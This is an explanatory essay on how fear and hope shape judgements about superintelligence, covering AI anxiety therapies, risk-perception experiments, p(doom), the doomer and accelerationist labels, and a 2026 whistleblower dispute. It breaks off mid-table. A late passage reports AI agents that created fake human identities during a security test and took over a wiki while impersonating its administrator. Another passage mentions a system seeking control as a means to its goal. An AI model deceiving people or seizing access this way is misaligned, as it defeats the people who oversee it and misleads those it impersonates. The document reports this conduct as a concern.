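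Two of the therapies in the review don't depend on the fear being exaggerated, so they could help a patient even if her therapist agrees with her forecast. In acceptance and commitment therapy, she learns to tell herself "I am having the thought that AI will kill us", which gives her some distance from the thought without denying it. She then asks what she could do today that matters to her, even while anxious. Meaning-centred psychotherapy helps people find value in their relationships, responsibilities and attitude to an uncertain future, and not only in their work.

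These treatments were developed for other kinds of distress. Jo writes that there are few intervention studies on AI anxiety of any kind, and that researchers don't yet know whether the recommended approaches work for it. It is reasonable to expect some benefit, since a racing heart at night is much the same whatever causes it. But a therapy that works by correcting exaggerated fears may work less well when nobody knows whether the fear is exaggerated.

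Advice from people in AI safety is no better tested, though they know the arguments and often share the fear. Mowshowitz's advice to keep saving money leaves people with something to live on if the forecasts prove wrong. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* separates a grim forecast from how to live with it, an approach that resembles acceptance and commitment therapy. A frightened newcomer may be relieved to talk to people who take her fear seriously. But if Thorstad is right about groupthink, talking only to them could make her more afraid.

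Frightened people may also turn to chatbots for comfort, which they can do at any hour and without embarrassment. Jo accepts that this can bring temporary relief but warns that vulnerable patients may come to rely on chatbots instead of people, become more isolated and stop seeking help. Clinicians should therefore ask anxious patients about their use of AI as well as their fears about it.

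## Do hope and despair bias judgements about AI?

People who dread superintelligence can't easily tell whether their fear came from their estimate of the danger or shaped it. People who long for it to bring a cure have the same problem with their optimism. Psychologists have shown that feelings can shift people's judgements of risk, but the experiments below asked about things such as nuclear power, terrorism and heart attacks. None concerned superintelligence, so nobody knows how far their results apply to it.

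### Liking a technology and judging it safe

Riskier technologies tend to be more beneficial, because people usually ban or abandon technologies that are dangerous and of little use. However, people tend to rate the technologies they consider riskier as less beneficial. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people derive both ratings from their overall good or bad feeling about a technology, a shortcut known as the affect heuristic.

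In one experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and alcoholic drinks. About half had only five seconds for each rating. The correlation between risk and benefit averaged −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. A correlation of −1 would mean the two always moved in exactly opposite directions, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 among the hurried students and almost zero among the rest. People without time to think presumably rely more on their feelings, but the sample is too small to give more than a rough idea of how much more.

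In the other experiment, 213 American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. Students who read that nuclear power has a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risks from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits. Similarly, students who read only about a technology's benefits tended to lower their rating of its risks.

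This was only a tendency. The texts had the intended effect on the rating they were about in half of the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 Americans and Britons and found much the same, except that reading about low benefits did not make people think a technology was riskier. They point out that neither study shows that feelings cause these results. For example, a student who reads that the government has inspectors at every nuclear plant might reason that the government would not make that effort for a useless technology.

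If the heuristic applies to AI, someone who hears that AI may cure cancer will like it more and conclude that it is also fairly safe. That would be a poor inference about superintelligence, because the same abilities would make it both useful and dangerous. An AI system that understood biology well enough to cure every infection could presumably also design a new pathogen. Someone who comes to believe that AI could produce such cures should probably take the danger more seriously too.

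Many people judge AI's benefits and risks separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measures perceived benefits and perceived risks independently because people may rate both as high. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, at least one in eight Americans thought AI was likely both to help cure diseases and to destroy humanity. They could still use the affect heuristic to some degree, since warmer feelings about AI might lower their estimate of the danger without removing it.

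### Fear, anger and hope

Different negative emotions can bias judgements of risk in opposite directions. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. In this respect, angry people resembled happy people more than fearful ones. Lerner and Keltner's explanation is that fear makes people feel uncertain and not in control, while anger makes them feel sure of what has happened and able to do something about it.

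They found the same pattern when they induced the emotions, which suggests that feelings can change estimates and don't merely follow from them. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports a similar experiment with a national sample of 973 Americans after the September 11 attacks. Fear raised their estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. Women gave more pessimistic estimates than men, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap.

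A later study, *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025), complicates the result for anger and adds one for hope. It repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies with 780 Americans, leaving out the one that induced emotions. Participants described how fearful, angry, happy and hopeful they generally were, then compared their own chances of experiencing 23 events with those of similar people. Some events were good, such as doubling their income, and others were bad, such as having a heart attack or being sued. The table shows how each trait was related to these answers after the researchers controlled for the other three.

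| People who are generally more… | Good events | Bad events |
|---|---|---|
| Fearful | No clear difference | Rated as more likely |
| Angry | Rated as more likely | Rated as more likely |
| Happy | No clear difference | Rated as less likely |
| Hopeful | Rated as more likely | No clear difference |

Angry people in this study expected more bad events, not fewer, and an AI catastrophe would be a bad event. So although a growing share of Americans feel angry about AI, according to Rutgers University, it is unclear whether their anger makes them think AI is more or less dangerous. The effect of fear is easier to predict, since fearful people expected more bad events in both the original research and the replication.

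Lu and colleagues expected hope to resemble fear when the outcome was ambiguous, because hopeful people also feel uncertain and not in control. Instead, hopeful people were more optimistic about such events, but only about good things happening to them. They didn't expect fewer disasters than other people did. If the same holds for AI, a hopeful person may exaggerate the chance of a cure for ageing without underestimating the chance of extinction.

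That conclusion calls for caution. The study is correlational, so people may be hopeful because their prospects really are better. It also measured hope with Snyder's scale, on which people rate their ability to reach their goals and find ways to do so. Someone who is confident of getting a new job may have no view about the future of humanity.

### Wanting it to be true

People also examine evidence less carefully when they like what it shows. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated this in 1992 by giving students a strip of paper that supposedly tested their saliva for an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who were told that an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result than those told it meant they were healthy, and more of them repeated the test.

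This is an example of motivated reasoning, in which a person's wishes affect how she looks for reasons and judges them. An engineer with valuable shares in an AI company might do something similar. When he reads that a safety technique works, he accepts the result, but when he reads that one fails, he spends an evening looking for mistakes in the experiment. Even if each of his objections is correct, he will end up too optimistic, because he never looked for mistakes in the good news.

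Psychologists have had more trouble demonstrating desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu called the effect "elusive" in 1995. In some of their experiments, people looked at beads of two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one colour. They didn't think the colour more likely when drawing it would win them money than when it would cost them money. But people estimating the chances of surviving superintelligence have nothing comparable to look at, so they have far more freedom to choose which arguments to believe.

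Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, so desirability bias should make people's p(doom) too low. A critic who attributes a high p(doom) to motivated reasoning as well has to find some other wish behind it. A campaigner might enjoy feeling that she understands what others miss, or might have given up a career to warn people and not want the sacrifice to have been pointless. Such motives are real, but they are easy to imagine for anybody. For example, a critic could also say that an AI engineer exaggerates the danger because it makes his work sound important.

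### Do forecasters put the singularity inside their own lifetimes?

The best-known accusation of wishful thinking concerns predicted dates. The writer Kevin Kelly proposed a rule that he named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the rule is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date still within the predictor's lifetime. The supposed motive is that people who hope the singularity will save them from death need it to arrive before they die, but a later date sounds more plausible.

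If the rule were true, the time people expect to wait for AI would fall steadily with age. Among people who expect to live to 80, a 30-year-old would predict AI in about 50 years and a 60-year-old in about 20.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 dated predictions of AI, which can be used to test the rule that people expect AI to arrive late in their own lifetimes. Before he found the predictors' ages, Stuart Armstrong guessed in a forum post, *AI timeline predictions*, that most of them had not been in their fifties or sixties, in which case the results seemed to contradict the rule. The ages later made it possible to check 65 of the predictions. Assuming that each predictor would live to 80, only about half of these placed AI within the predictor's lifetime.

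AI Impacts later found a correlation of −0.017 between age and expected waiting time in the same database. Older people expected AI sooner, which fits the rule, but the difference was negligible. AI Impacts concluded that the rule probably doesn't hold for predictions of human-level AI, or that its effect is very weak or hidden by something else.

Both checks could miss wishful thinking among the people most likely to have it. Kelly's rule is about favourable predictions, but the database also includes forecasters who dreaded AI or had no strong feelings about it. A lifespan of 80 years is a poor assumption for people who hope that technology will extend their lives. Ray Kurzweil, who hopes to be alive in 2045, predicted human-level AI for 2029, the year he turns 81, so this test would count him as expecting it after his death.

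Armstrong and Sotala did find signs of poor forecasting. The experts contradicted one another, their predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and both groups most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. A date 20 years ahead is close enough to interest people but too far away for anyone to hold the forecaster to it soon. Someone could choose such a date to protect his reputation, even if he had no hope of living for ever.

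The accusation fits recent forecasts even less well. A forecaster in his thirties can expect to be alive in both 2028 and 2045, so wanting to live to see an automated coder gives him no reason to predict the earlier date. He might still want it sooner out of ordinary impatience, but that is not the bias the Maes-Garreau law describes.

### Explaining a belief away

Optimists and pessimists about AI try to discredit each other's beliefs by explaining where they came from. Marc Andreessen dismisses fear of AI as a victim mentality, while pessimists accuse him and other optimists of wishful thinking.

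A LessWrong member named Valentine made a gentler version of this argument about fear in a 2022 post called "Here's the exit". He suggested that some readers who felt doomed were caught in something like an addiction. On his account, a person may use urgent thinking to escape a painful fear that has little to do with AI, and stories about the end of the world then make the urgency seem justified. He advised such readers to step away and let their bodies calm down.

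That may be good advice for someone who can't sleep, whatever the truth about AI. To turn it into a reason for thinking AI less dangerous, one needs an argument like this:

1. She believes that AI will probably kill everyone because she is anxious by temperament, or because the belief meets some need.
2. She would have the same temperament and needs even if AI were perfectly safe.
3. So the fact that she believes it is no evidence that AI is dangerous, and people should discount her belief.

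Philosophers call this a debunking argument. In the version aimed at hope, her anxiety becomes a man's fear of death, which he would feel whether or not the singularity was coming. The argument from religious form works the same way, but it explains the belief by shared culture instead of individual temperament.

The first step is hard to establish. A calm person can read the arguments about alignment, conclude that the danger is large and only then become afraid, in which case her belief caused her fear, not the reverse. People can also fear an idea without believing it. In the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, more people had felt anxious about Roko's Basilisk than thought the argument for it was correct, so the argument seems to have frightened some people who rejected it.

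The argument also applies to people who aren't afraid. Suppose that anxious people give an average p(doom) of 30%, that calm people give 3%, and that temperament explains the whole difference. Both figures then deserve the same discount, because the calm people would be calm even if the danger were great. A critic of fear can't dismiss the 30% for this reason and keep the 3%. If both figures are worthless as evidence, they don't support an estimate of zero either, so anyone who predicts that AI will be fine needs other reasons.

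People often treat safety as the default, so they ask what is wrong with someone who expects a catastrophe but seldom ask why someone else doesn't. That is reasonable for familiar things such as bridges, because long experience shows that nearly all of them stay up. Nobody has experience of living with a superintelligence, so it isn't clear that either safety or catastrophe should be the default.

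A debunking argument, like the argument from religious form, would not refute the technical arguments even if it succeeded. If a nervous engineer calculates that a bridge will collapse, her colleagues should check the calculation, because her nerves might explain why she did it but don't show that it is wrong.

Temperament matters more when people can't check the arguments and have to rely on somebody's judgement. A member of parliament who has read no research on alignment might reasonably give less weight to an adviser who has predicted five catastrophes that never came, and she should be equally wary of one who has dismissed five warnings that proved right. In both cases the adviser's record is better evidence of his judgement than his personality is.

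Temperament can also affect which arguments exist. If anxious people are more likely to go into AI safety, they will have spent years looking for ways AI could go wrong, while few people will have looked as hard for ways it could go right. Each argument might be sound, but an outsider who read them all would still get a distorted impression. The same would happen if enthusiasts ran the AI companies and spent years listing AI's benefits. Readers can correct for this by looking for the best arguments on the neglected side, but not by discounting everyone who seems worried.

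### Why informed people still disagree

If fear or hope were the main reason informed people disagree about AI, one might expect long, careful discussion to bring their estimates closer together. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to discuss the risk from AI and look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Some were AI experts who were worried about the risk, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

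The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other's estimate. Learning the answer to the best question they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

These results count against the explanation that the worried people were only temporarily frightened or hadn't heard the other side. They don't rule out a lasting difference in temperament, which a few weeks of discussion wouldn't remove. But the two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics weren't optimistic about AI either, so the groups seem to have disagreed more about how soon it could do so much damage, and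 how much evidence an extraordinary prediction needs, than about whether to be pessimistic.

Koçak and colleagues studied Lex Fridman's podcast to find the sources of public disagreement about existential risk. They paired every optimistic conclusion about this risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. They first used language models to assess whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions, and the models classified 82% of the pairs as inconsistent. They then used the models to look for the premises in each disagreement on which the other differences depended.

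| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers talked a lot about present facts but disagreed about them relatively little. About two thirds of the root disagreements concerned the future or cause and effect. Yann LeCun, for example, expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. Roman Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without errors for a hundred years or more.

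Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people reason as they do, and they note that what people say may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions. Feelings could still play a part even though few of the disagreements were about values. Fear doesn't usually change people's minds about whether extinction would be bad, but in the experiments it changed how likely participants thought bad events were. Forecasts were one of the main things the podcast's guests disagreed about.

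The evidence is mixed on whether feelings matter most for judgements about ambiguous events, those that are neither clearly within people's control nor clearly beyond it. Superintelligence is probably such an event, since people disagree about whether anybody could control it. When Lu and colleagues used Lerner and Keltner's list of ambiguous events, fear was more strongly linked to pessimism about those events than about the others. When they sorted the events by how certain and controllable their own participants thought them, the link was no stronger for the ambiguous ones. Even so, the technical evidence about AI leaves plenty of room for judgement. Someone deciding whether a safety technique that works today will work on a far more capable system can't look up the answer, and her mood might influence her conclusion.

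However, the effects in the experiments were modest. Reading about nuclear safety lowered the students' rating of the risk by less than one point out of ten, whereas the worried forecasters' estimate of 20% was more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The two scales cannot be compared directly, but only a far stronger effect than any of these could explain most of the gap between the forecasters. Feelings seem more likely to move someone's estimate from 10% to 15% than from 0.12% to 20%.

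Researchers could test this by adapting the terrorism experiment. They could make one group afraid and leave another calm, give both the same arguments about superintelligence, and then ask for their p(doom). To study temperament as well, they could measure how anxious people are before they hear the arguments, and see whether more anxious people find them more convincing.

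## How do hope and despair divide the debate?

People who disagree about superintelligence often label one another doomers or accelerationists. Each word combines a forecast, a feeling and a political position, but these don't have to go together. An engineer might think AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone and still hurry to build it, because she trusts her own company more than its rivals. Her critics will probably call her both, though neither word describes her well.

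### Where the labels came from

By 2008, people on internet forums about oil running out were using "doomer" for those who expected society to collapse. Some of these doomers prepared to survive, while others were resigned. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan began drawing the doomer as a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had stopped trying. A year later the word spread to people who thought it was too late to prevent a climate catastrophe. It therefore suggests someone who has given up, but many of the people now called doomers in the AI debate have not. Yudkowsky, for example, whose estimate of the danger is among the highest, campaigns for a treaty.

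Accelerationism began as a theory about capitalism. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land, then at the University of Warwick, described capitalism as a force that would transform society if it sped up enough. Four pseudonymous writers turned this idea into "effective accelerationism" in a May 2022 newsletter. The name plays on effective altruism, many of whose followers want AI companies to be more careful. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that the best known of the four, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

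Effective accelerationists chose their own name and put "e/acc" in their social media profiles to show their allegiance. "Doomer" is more often an insult, as is "decel", which is used for anyone who wants to slow AI development. People who have adopted a label, or had to defend themselves against one, may find it harder to change their minds, because revising an estimate can look like switching sides.

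### What's your p(doom)?

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a comment on LessWrong in May 2009. The term remained shorthand, and partly a dark joke, among people interested in AI safety until 2023, when well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the danger. Guests at dinner parties in the San Francisco Bay Area have used "What's your p(doom)?" to start a conversation.

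King (2024) called the term "p(doom)" actively harmful in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, though he described his view as speculation based on many arguments on Twitter. One of his complaints is that people use the term for quite different predictions. He also points out that two people with different numbers may really disagree about whether language models can reach general intelligence, or about how hard a superintelligence is to align.

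Even one person can give several estimates of the risk. In 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to between 10% and 20% to account for other people's opinions. A journalist can make either man sound desperate or fairly calm by choosing which figure to quote.

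People who don't know what a p(doom) estimate measures are likely to respond to how hopeful or bleak it sounds. The word "doom" makes this worse. *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that the word suggests something inevitable, although the number is only a probability. The Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times called the view that AI will lead to human extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts. Yet when AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power within a century. Calling a researcher who says 5% a doomer groups her with someone who says 95%, even though she doesn't expect extinction.

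Some estimates of the probability of AI doom are easier to understand as declarations of loyalty. Marc Andreessen has given 0% and Roman Yampolskiy at least 99.9%. It is hard to see what evidence about an unprecedented event could justify either, though Yampolskiy would reply that he has arguments that nobody can control a superintelligence. Giving any estimate also shows that a person belongs to the group that takes the question seriously.

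A person's estimate of the risk from advanced AI is a poor guide to what they will do about it. Bengio, an academic who warns about advanced AI, put the risk at about 20% in 2023. Dario Amodei, who runs a company that builds advanced AI, put it at 25% in 2025.

### Hysteria, comfort and rage

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he argued that it and OpenAI were racing towards AI that could improve itself, and were gambling with everyone's lives. A podcast speaker quoted in French in Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) dismissed this as the same alarmist hysteria he had long heard from such people. He said it rested only on vague impressions, and he asked for data, reports or leaked documents.

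The speaker was right that whistleblowers normally reveal secrets and that Coxon had revealed none, but Coxon's argument didn't depend on secrets. AI companies say openly that their systems help to build the next ones, and the attack on Hugging Face was public knowledge. Calling Coxon hysterical doesn't show that the companies aren't racing, or that self-improving AI would be easy to control.

Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* treats sceptics the same way. It sets out a sceptical argument in steps: bigger language models are bringing smaller improvements, the limits are permanent, and so superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever. Evidence could support or undermine each step, but the title suggests that people believe the conclusion because it comforts them. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer treats enthusiasts similarly. He complains that the press constantly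 publishes claims that AI will exterminate humanity or create utopia, and his title attributes rage to those who still feel that nobody is listening.

### Expectations that help to fulfil themselves

Sociologists of expectations, such as Harro van Lente, study how promises and warnings affect a technology before it exists. A promise attracts investors, who pay researchers to try to fulfil it. Once enough companies join in, the rest have to follow or risk falling behind. In 1965, for instance, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip makers later planned around this pace because they expected their rivals to keep to it, which helped to make the prediction true.

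Frightening predictions can also attract people who build technology. In a 1960s short story, Arthur C. Clarke imagined a telephone network that becomes conscious and wipes out humanity. According to Religion News Service, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, later credited the story with inspiring him.

Fear of what others might build has had a more direct effect on AI companies. The founders of OpenAI worried in 2015 about what would happen if Google developed advanced AI first. Some employees came to doubt that OpenAI was careful enough, and left to found Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who funds groups that warn about AI, was also an early investor in Anthropic. At each stage the founders could reason that powerful AI was coming anyway, so careful people had better build it. But each new company gave the others another rival to fear and to compete with for researchers and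 money. The founders may have made the technology safer, but they probably also sped up its arrival.

Governments also act on expectations. Donald Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture to support AI development, days into his second term, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Warnings have led to laws and meetings about systems that don't exist yet. The campaign group Encode pushed for California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the British government held a summit on AI safety in November 2023.

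A warning can therefore help to bring about the future it describes if it mostly persuades ambitious people to build the technology before someone worse does, or help to prevent that future if it mostly persuades governments to restrict the technology. Yudkowsky's warnings seem to have done some of both.

Expectations alone aren't enough, however. Japan's Fifth Generation project had money, talent and government support, but still failed because the technology didn't work well enough. Companies also have ordinary reasons to build AI. *Sociotechnical Factors of Institutional Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023), a Cambridge dissertation, considers the ideology of the singularity as one possible explanation, alongside Silicon Valley's business model and the wish to replace human workers.

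### Is doom a form of advertising?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts as warnings. If a salesman claims his AI can persuade anybody of anything, and a critic warns that it will brainwash the nation, both are telling the public that it works. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to warnings of AI doom, saying that people claim a technology could ruin us all when they are selling something.

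Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make a similar case in their book *The AI Con*. They accept that some signatories of public statements about extinction are genuinely concerned, but they think others, such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, talk about danger to attract investment. The journalist Adam Becker goes further and argues that even sincere warnings of doom serve AI companies' interests by making AI seem powerful. Amazon used the fear in a Super Bowl commercial in which its assistant Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways. But the joke only works if viewers don't believe it, so the commercial is poor evidence that real fear sells assistants.

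Some people have given up money to issue these warnings. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). He still has a financial interest in the industry because he kept his OpenAI shares, but a strict slowdown would presumably lower their value.

Some heads of AI companies have also called for limits on their own products. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk want to pace the development of the most advanced AI, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose a broad slowdown. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He seems to have found their calls suspicious, but the risk of bankruptcy is also a good reason to doubt that the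 calls are advertising.

Critics can answer that some rules would help the companies that ask for them. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) notes that leading companies often say only firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build general AI. Such a licence would protect them from newcomers. A limit on how fast everyone can train new systems would hurt the leaders more, because they have the most to lose by waiting. So it matters which rules executives support, and whether they still support them when the rules apply to them.

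None of this explains the warnings of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to ban the product. Becker claims that their warnings help the industry anyway, but this is a claim about effects, not motives, and supporting it would require evidence of what investors and customers do after hearing such warnings.

### Whose fear is it?

Other critics think talk of extinction expresses the worries of a small, privileged group. Syed Mustafa Ali, who studies computing from a decolonial perspective, takes this criticism furthest in his 2019 article "'White Crisis' and/as 'Existential Risk'". By "White Crisis" he means the feeling among white people that their global dominance is under threat. He argues that fear of AI and hope for a posthuman future are both closely tied to this feeling and help preserve white dominance while others are challenging it. On this view, talk of a threat to "humanity"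 hides the fact that colonized peoples have already lived through the end of their worlds.

Grba's criticism is more about who does the research. He draws on a 2021 study by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, which found that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy Western countries. He thinks this affects what they count as a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's early definition, for example, covered both a nuclear holocaust and a future in which people live sustainably and fairly but never develop much more technology. Someone who doesn't long for a posthuman future might call the second a success. Grba also points out that Bostrom wrote a racist email in 1996, and that his 2023 apology did not withdraw the email's central claim about race and intelligence.

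Many people outside this group now share the fear of extinction. In the polls of autumn 2026, perhaps a third of American adults took the danger very seriously, and Democrats were more worried than Republicans. It would be strange to call all these people privileged. However, the polls mostly covered rich Western countries, and the public may have picked up the fear from the group that Ali and Grba criticize. Ali could also reply that a fear can serve the powerful no matter how many people feel it, just as many poor people have supported empires.

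The criticism is stronger about values than about forecasts. A more varied group of researchers might well define catastrophe differently or care more about who bears the risks. But a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill both the colonized and the colonizers, no matter who had first warned of it.

Grba separately argues that nobody can predict superintelligence, because nobody has a precise definition of intelligence and the event would have no precedent. He also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. But the usual warning doesn't require that, since a system might seek control as a means to its goal, as a company buys land to build a factory. And if superintelligence is unpredictable, people can't be confident that it will be safe either.

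### The hoax and the publicity campaign

On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon's warning, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also blamed a "sick conspiracy" and compared the alarm to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. That day he phoned Huang during a live interview and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". His adviser David Sacks had already spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated psychological operation tied to the election season.

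Coxon's critics offered some evidence of coordination. The first two items below come from the podcast that Ciel Voilé translated. The third comes from Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), and the last comes from the news site Pirate Wires, via RedState.

| Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal published its story minutes before Coxon's own posts | He had planned the announcement with the newspaper |
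| Staff of three groups concerned with AI risk shared his posts within 15 minutes | They knew him or were expecting the posts |
| A foundation that backs work on AI risk gave him a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 | He had ties to the movement long before he joined Anthropic |
| A communications firm, DEY., tried to book him for an interview on 9 September | He had professional help by the day after the announcement |

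Coxon denied that anyone had organized his resignation. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had consulted others who had left AI companies but had made the decision himself, and that nobody could manufacture such a response. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", he answered, "Not at all." He told the Washington Post that he hadn't worked with any organization to promote the announcement before posting it, though he acknowledged a group chat of about ten people who helped spread it. Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, suspected that this wording left him loopholes.

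His answer to the Post is consistent with the email DEY. sent the day after the announcement. His answer to Baier is harder to defend if, as two people told Pirate Wires, the firm was already working for him. Neither he nor the firm answered the site's questions. The firm has worked for Yudkowsky, but also for Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the movement that worries about extinction, so its involvement doesn't prove that the movement was behind the announcement.

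If Coxon had help with publicity, his denial was misleading, but his warning could still be true and sincere. Companies, charities and governments all plan their announcements. Townhall concedes that its findings don't necessarily disprove what he said. To show that the alarm was a hoax, Trump would need evidence that the people spreading it didn't believe it. Yudkowsky and others have been warning of the same danger for well over a decade, so a plot for the 2026 elections is an unlikely explanation.

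Trump has a financial interest in the matter. The New Republic reports that he spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. Owning shares doesn't make him or Coxon wrong.

His posts may matter most for how people hear the next warning. Althouse, who distrusted Coxon's denial, was also sorry to see the issue become a fight between left and right, as climate change had. If that happens, voters may judge a researcher's estimate by which party it helps.

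### People who reject both moods

Many people who work on AI expect neither salvation nor doom from it, and some of them study the harm it already does. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, describes systems that have wrongly denied people state benefits, and mistranslations that led officials to refuse refugees asylum. She writes that few people could object to "safety" after such cases, but that the organizers of the British summit had a different kind in mind. Bender and Hanna likewise advise people to ignore visions of utopia and apocalypse, and to look at who has power now and what AI is doing to jobs, the environment and public information.

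Vinsel thinks critics of technology are often distracted too. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes his complaint that academics who denounce injustice tend to study fashionable new inventions, which few people use yet, instead of the technologies that hurt people today.

Others see AI as an ordinary technology. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society about as slowly as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by familiar means. A Wall Street Journal column carried by To Vima gives one reason for such confidence. Just as an electric switch has to work millions of times in unimportant places before anyone puts it in a nuclear power plant, AI will have to work reliably on small decisions, such as recommending television programmes, before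 anyone trusts it with large ones.

That is how careful engineers behave, but it assumes that the trials are harmless. This is true of a switch on a test bench but may not be true of an AI agent. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) describes agents that created fake human identities during a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute, and others that took over an old German-language wiki and impersonated its administrator. Someone can reject the language of doom and still take the danger seriously, as Moody does. He dislikes the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person and hides other important issues, but he finds the incidents worrying.

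When the debate is framed as salvation against doom, people with other views tend to be mislabeled. Accelerationists may call a lawyer a "decel" for wanting a regulator to inspect welfare algorithms, although she has no wish to stop AI research. People who fear extinction may tell her that her concerns are trivial. An economist who expects AI to spread slowly may be told that he is comforting himself, although he has made a testable forecast.

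Asking these people for their p(doom) doesn't help much. The lawyer might say 1%, or 10%, or that she has no idea. Whatever her answer, her clients would still have lost their benefits to a faulty program, and she would still have the same case to argue.

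## Do frightening or hopeful messages move people to act?

Campaigners who warn about superintelligence want people to act, for example by calling a legislator or joining a protest. Frightening them may not be enough, because someone can find a warning terrifying and still do nothing. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. They have tested fear appeals on tens of thousands of people, mostly with messages about health.

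### Two judgements

Witte (1992) proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*. In this model, a person who receives a frightening message makes two judgements, one after the other.

1. She first judges the threat: how bad the danger is, and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, she judges whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).

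If a frightened reader thinks the recommended action would work and that she can do it, she tries to control the danger. If not, she tries to control her fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the writer is manipulating her. Witte argues that fear itself leads people to reject the message, and that they accept it because of what they think about the threat and their power to avert it.

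Two invented messages about AI both begin, "AI companies are racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control. Within ten years, one of them could kill everyone, including your children." The first stops there. The second adds, "Next month the Senate votes on a bill that would let inspectors halt the most dangerous projects. Phone calls from voters changed two senators' minds last year. Calling takes three minutes, and the number is below."

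| What the reader asks | Warning alone | Warning with an action |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is it? | Everyone would die | Everyone would die |
| Could it affect me? | Yes, within ten years | Yes, within ten years |
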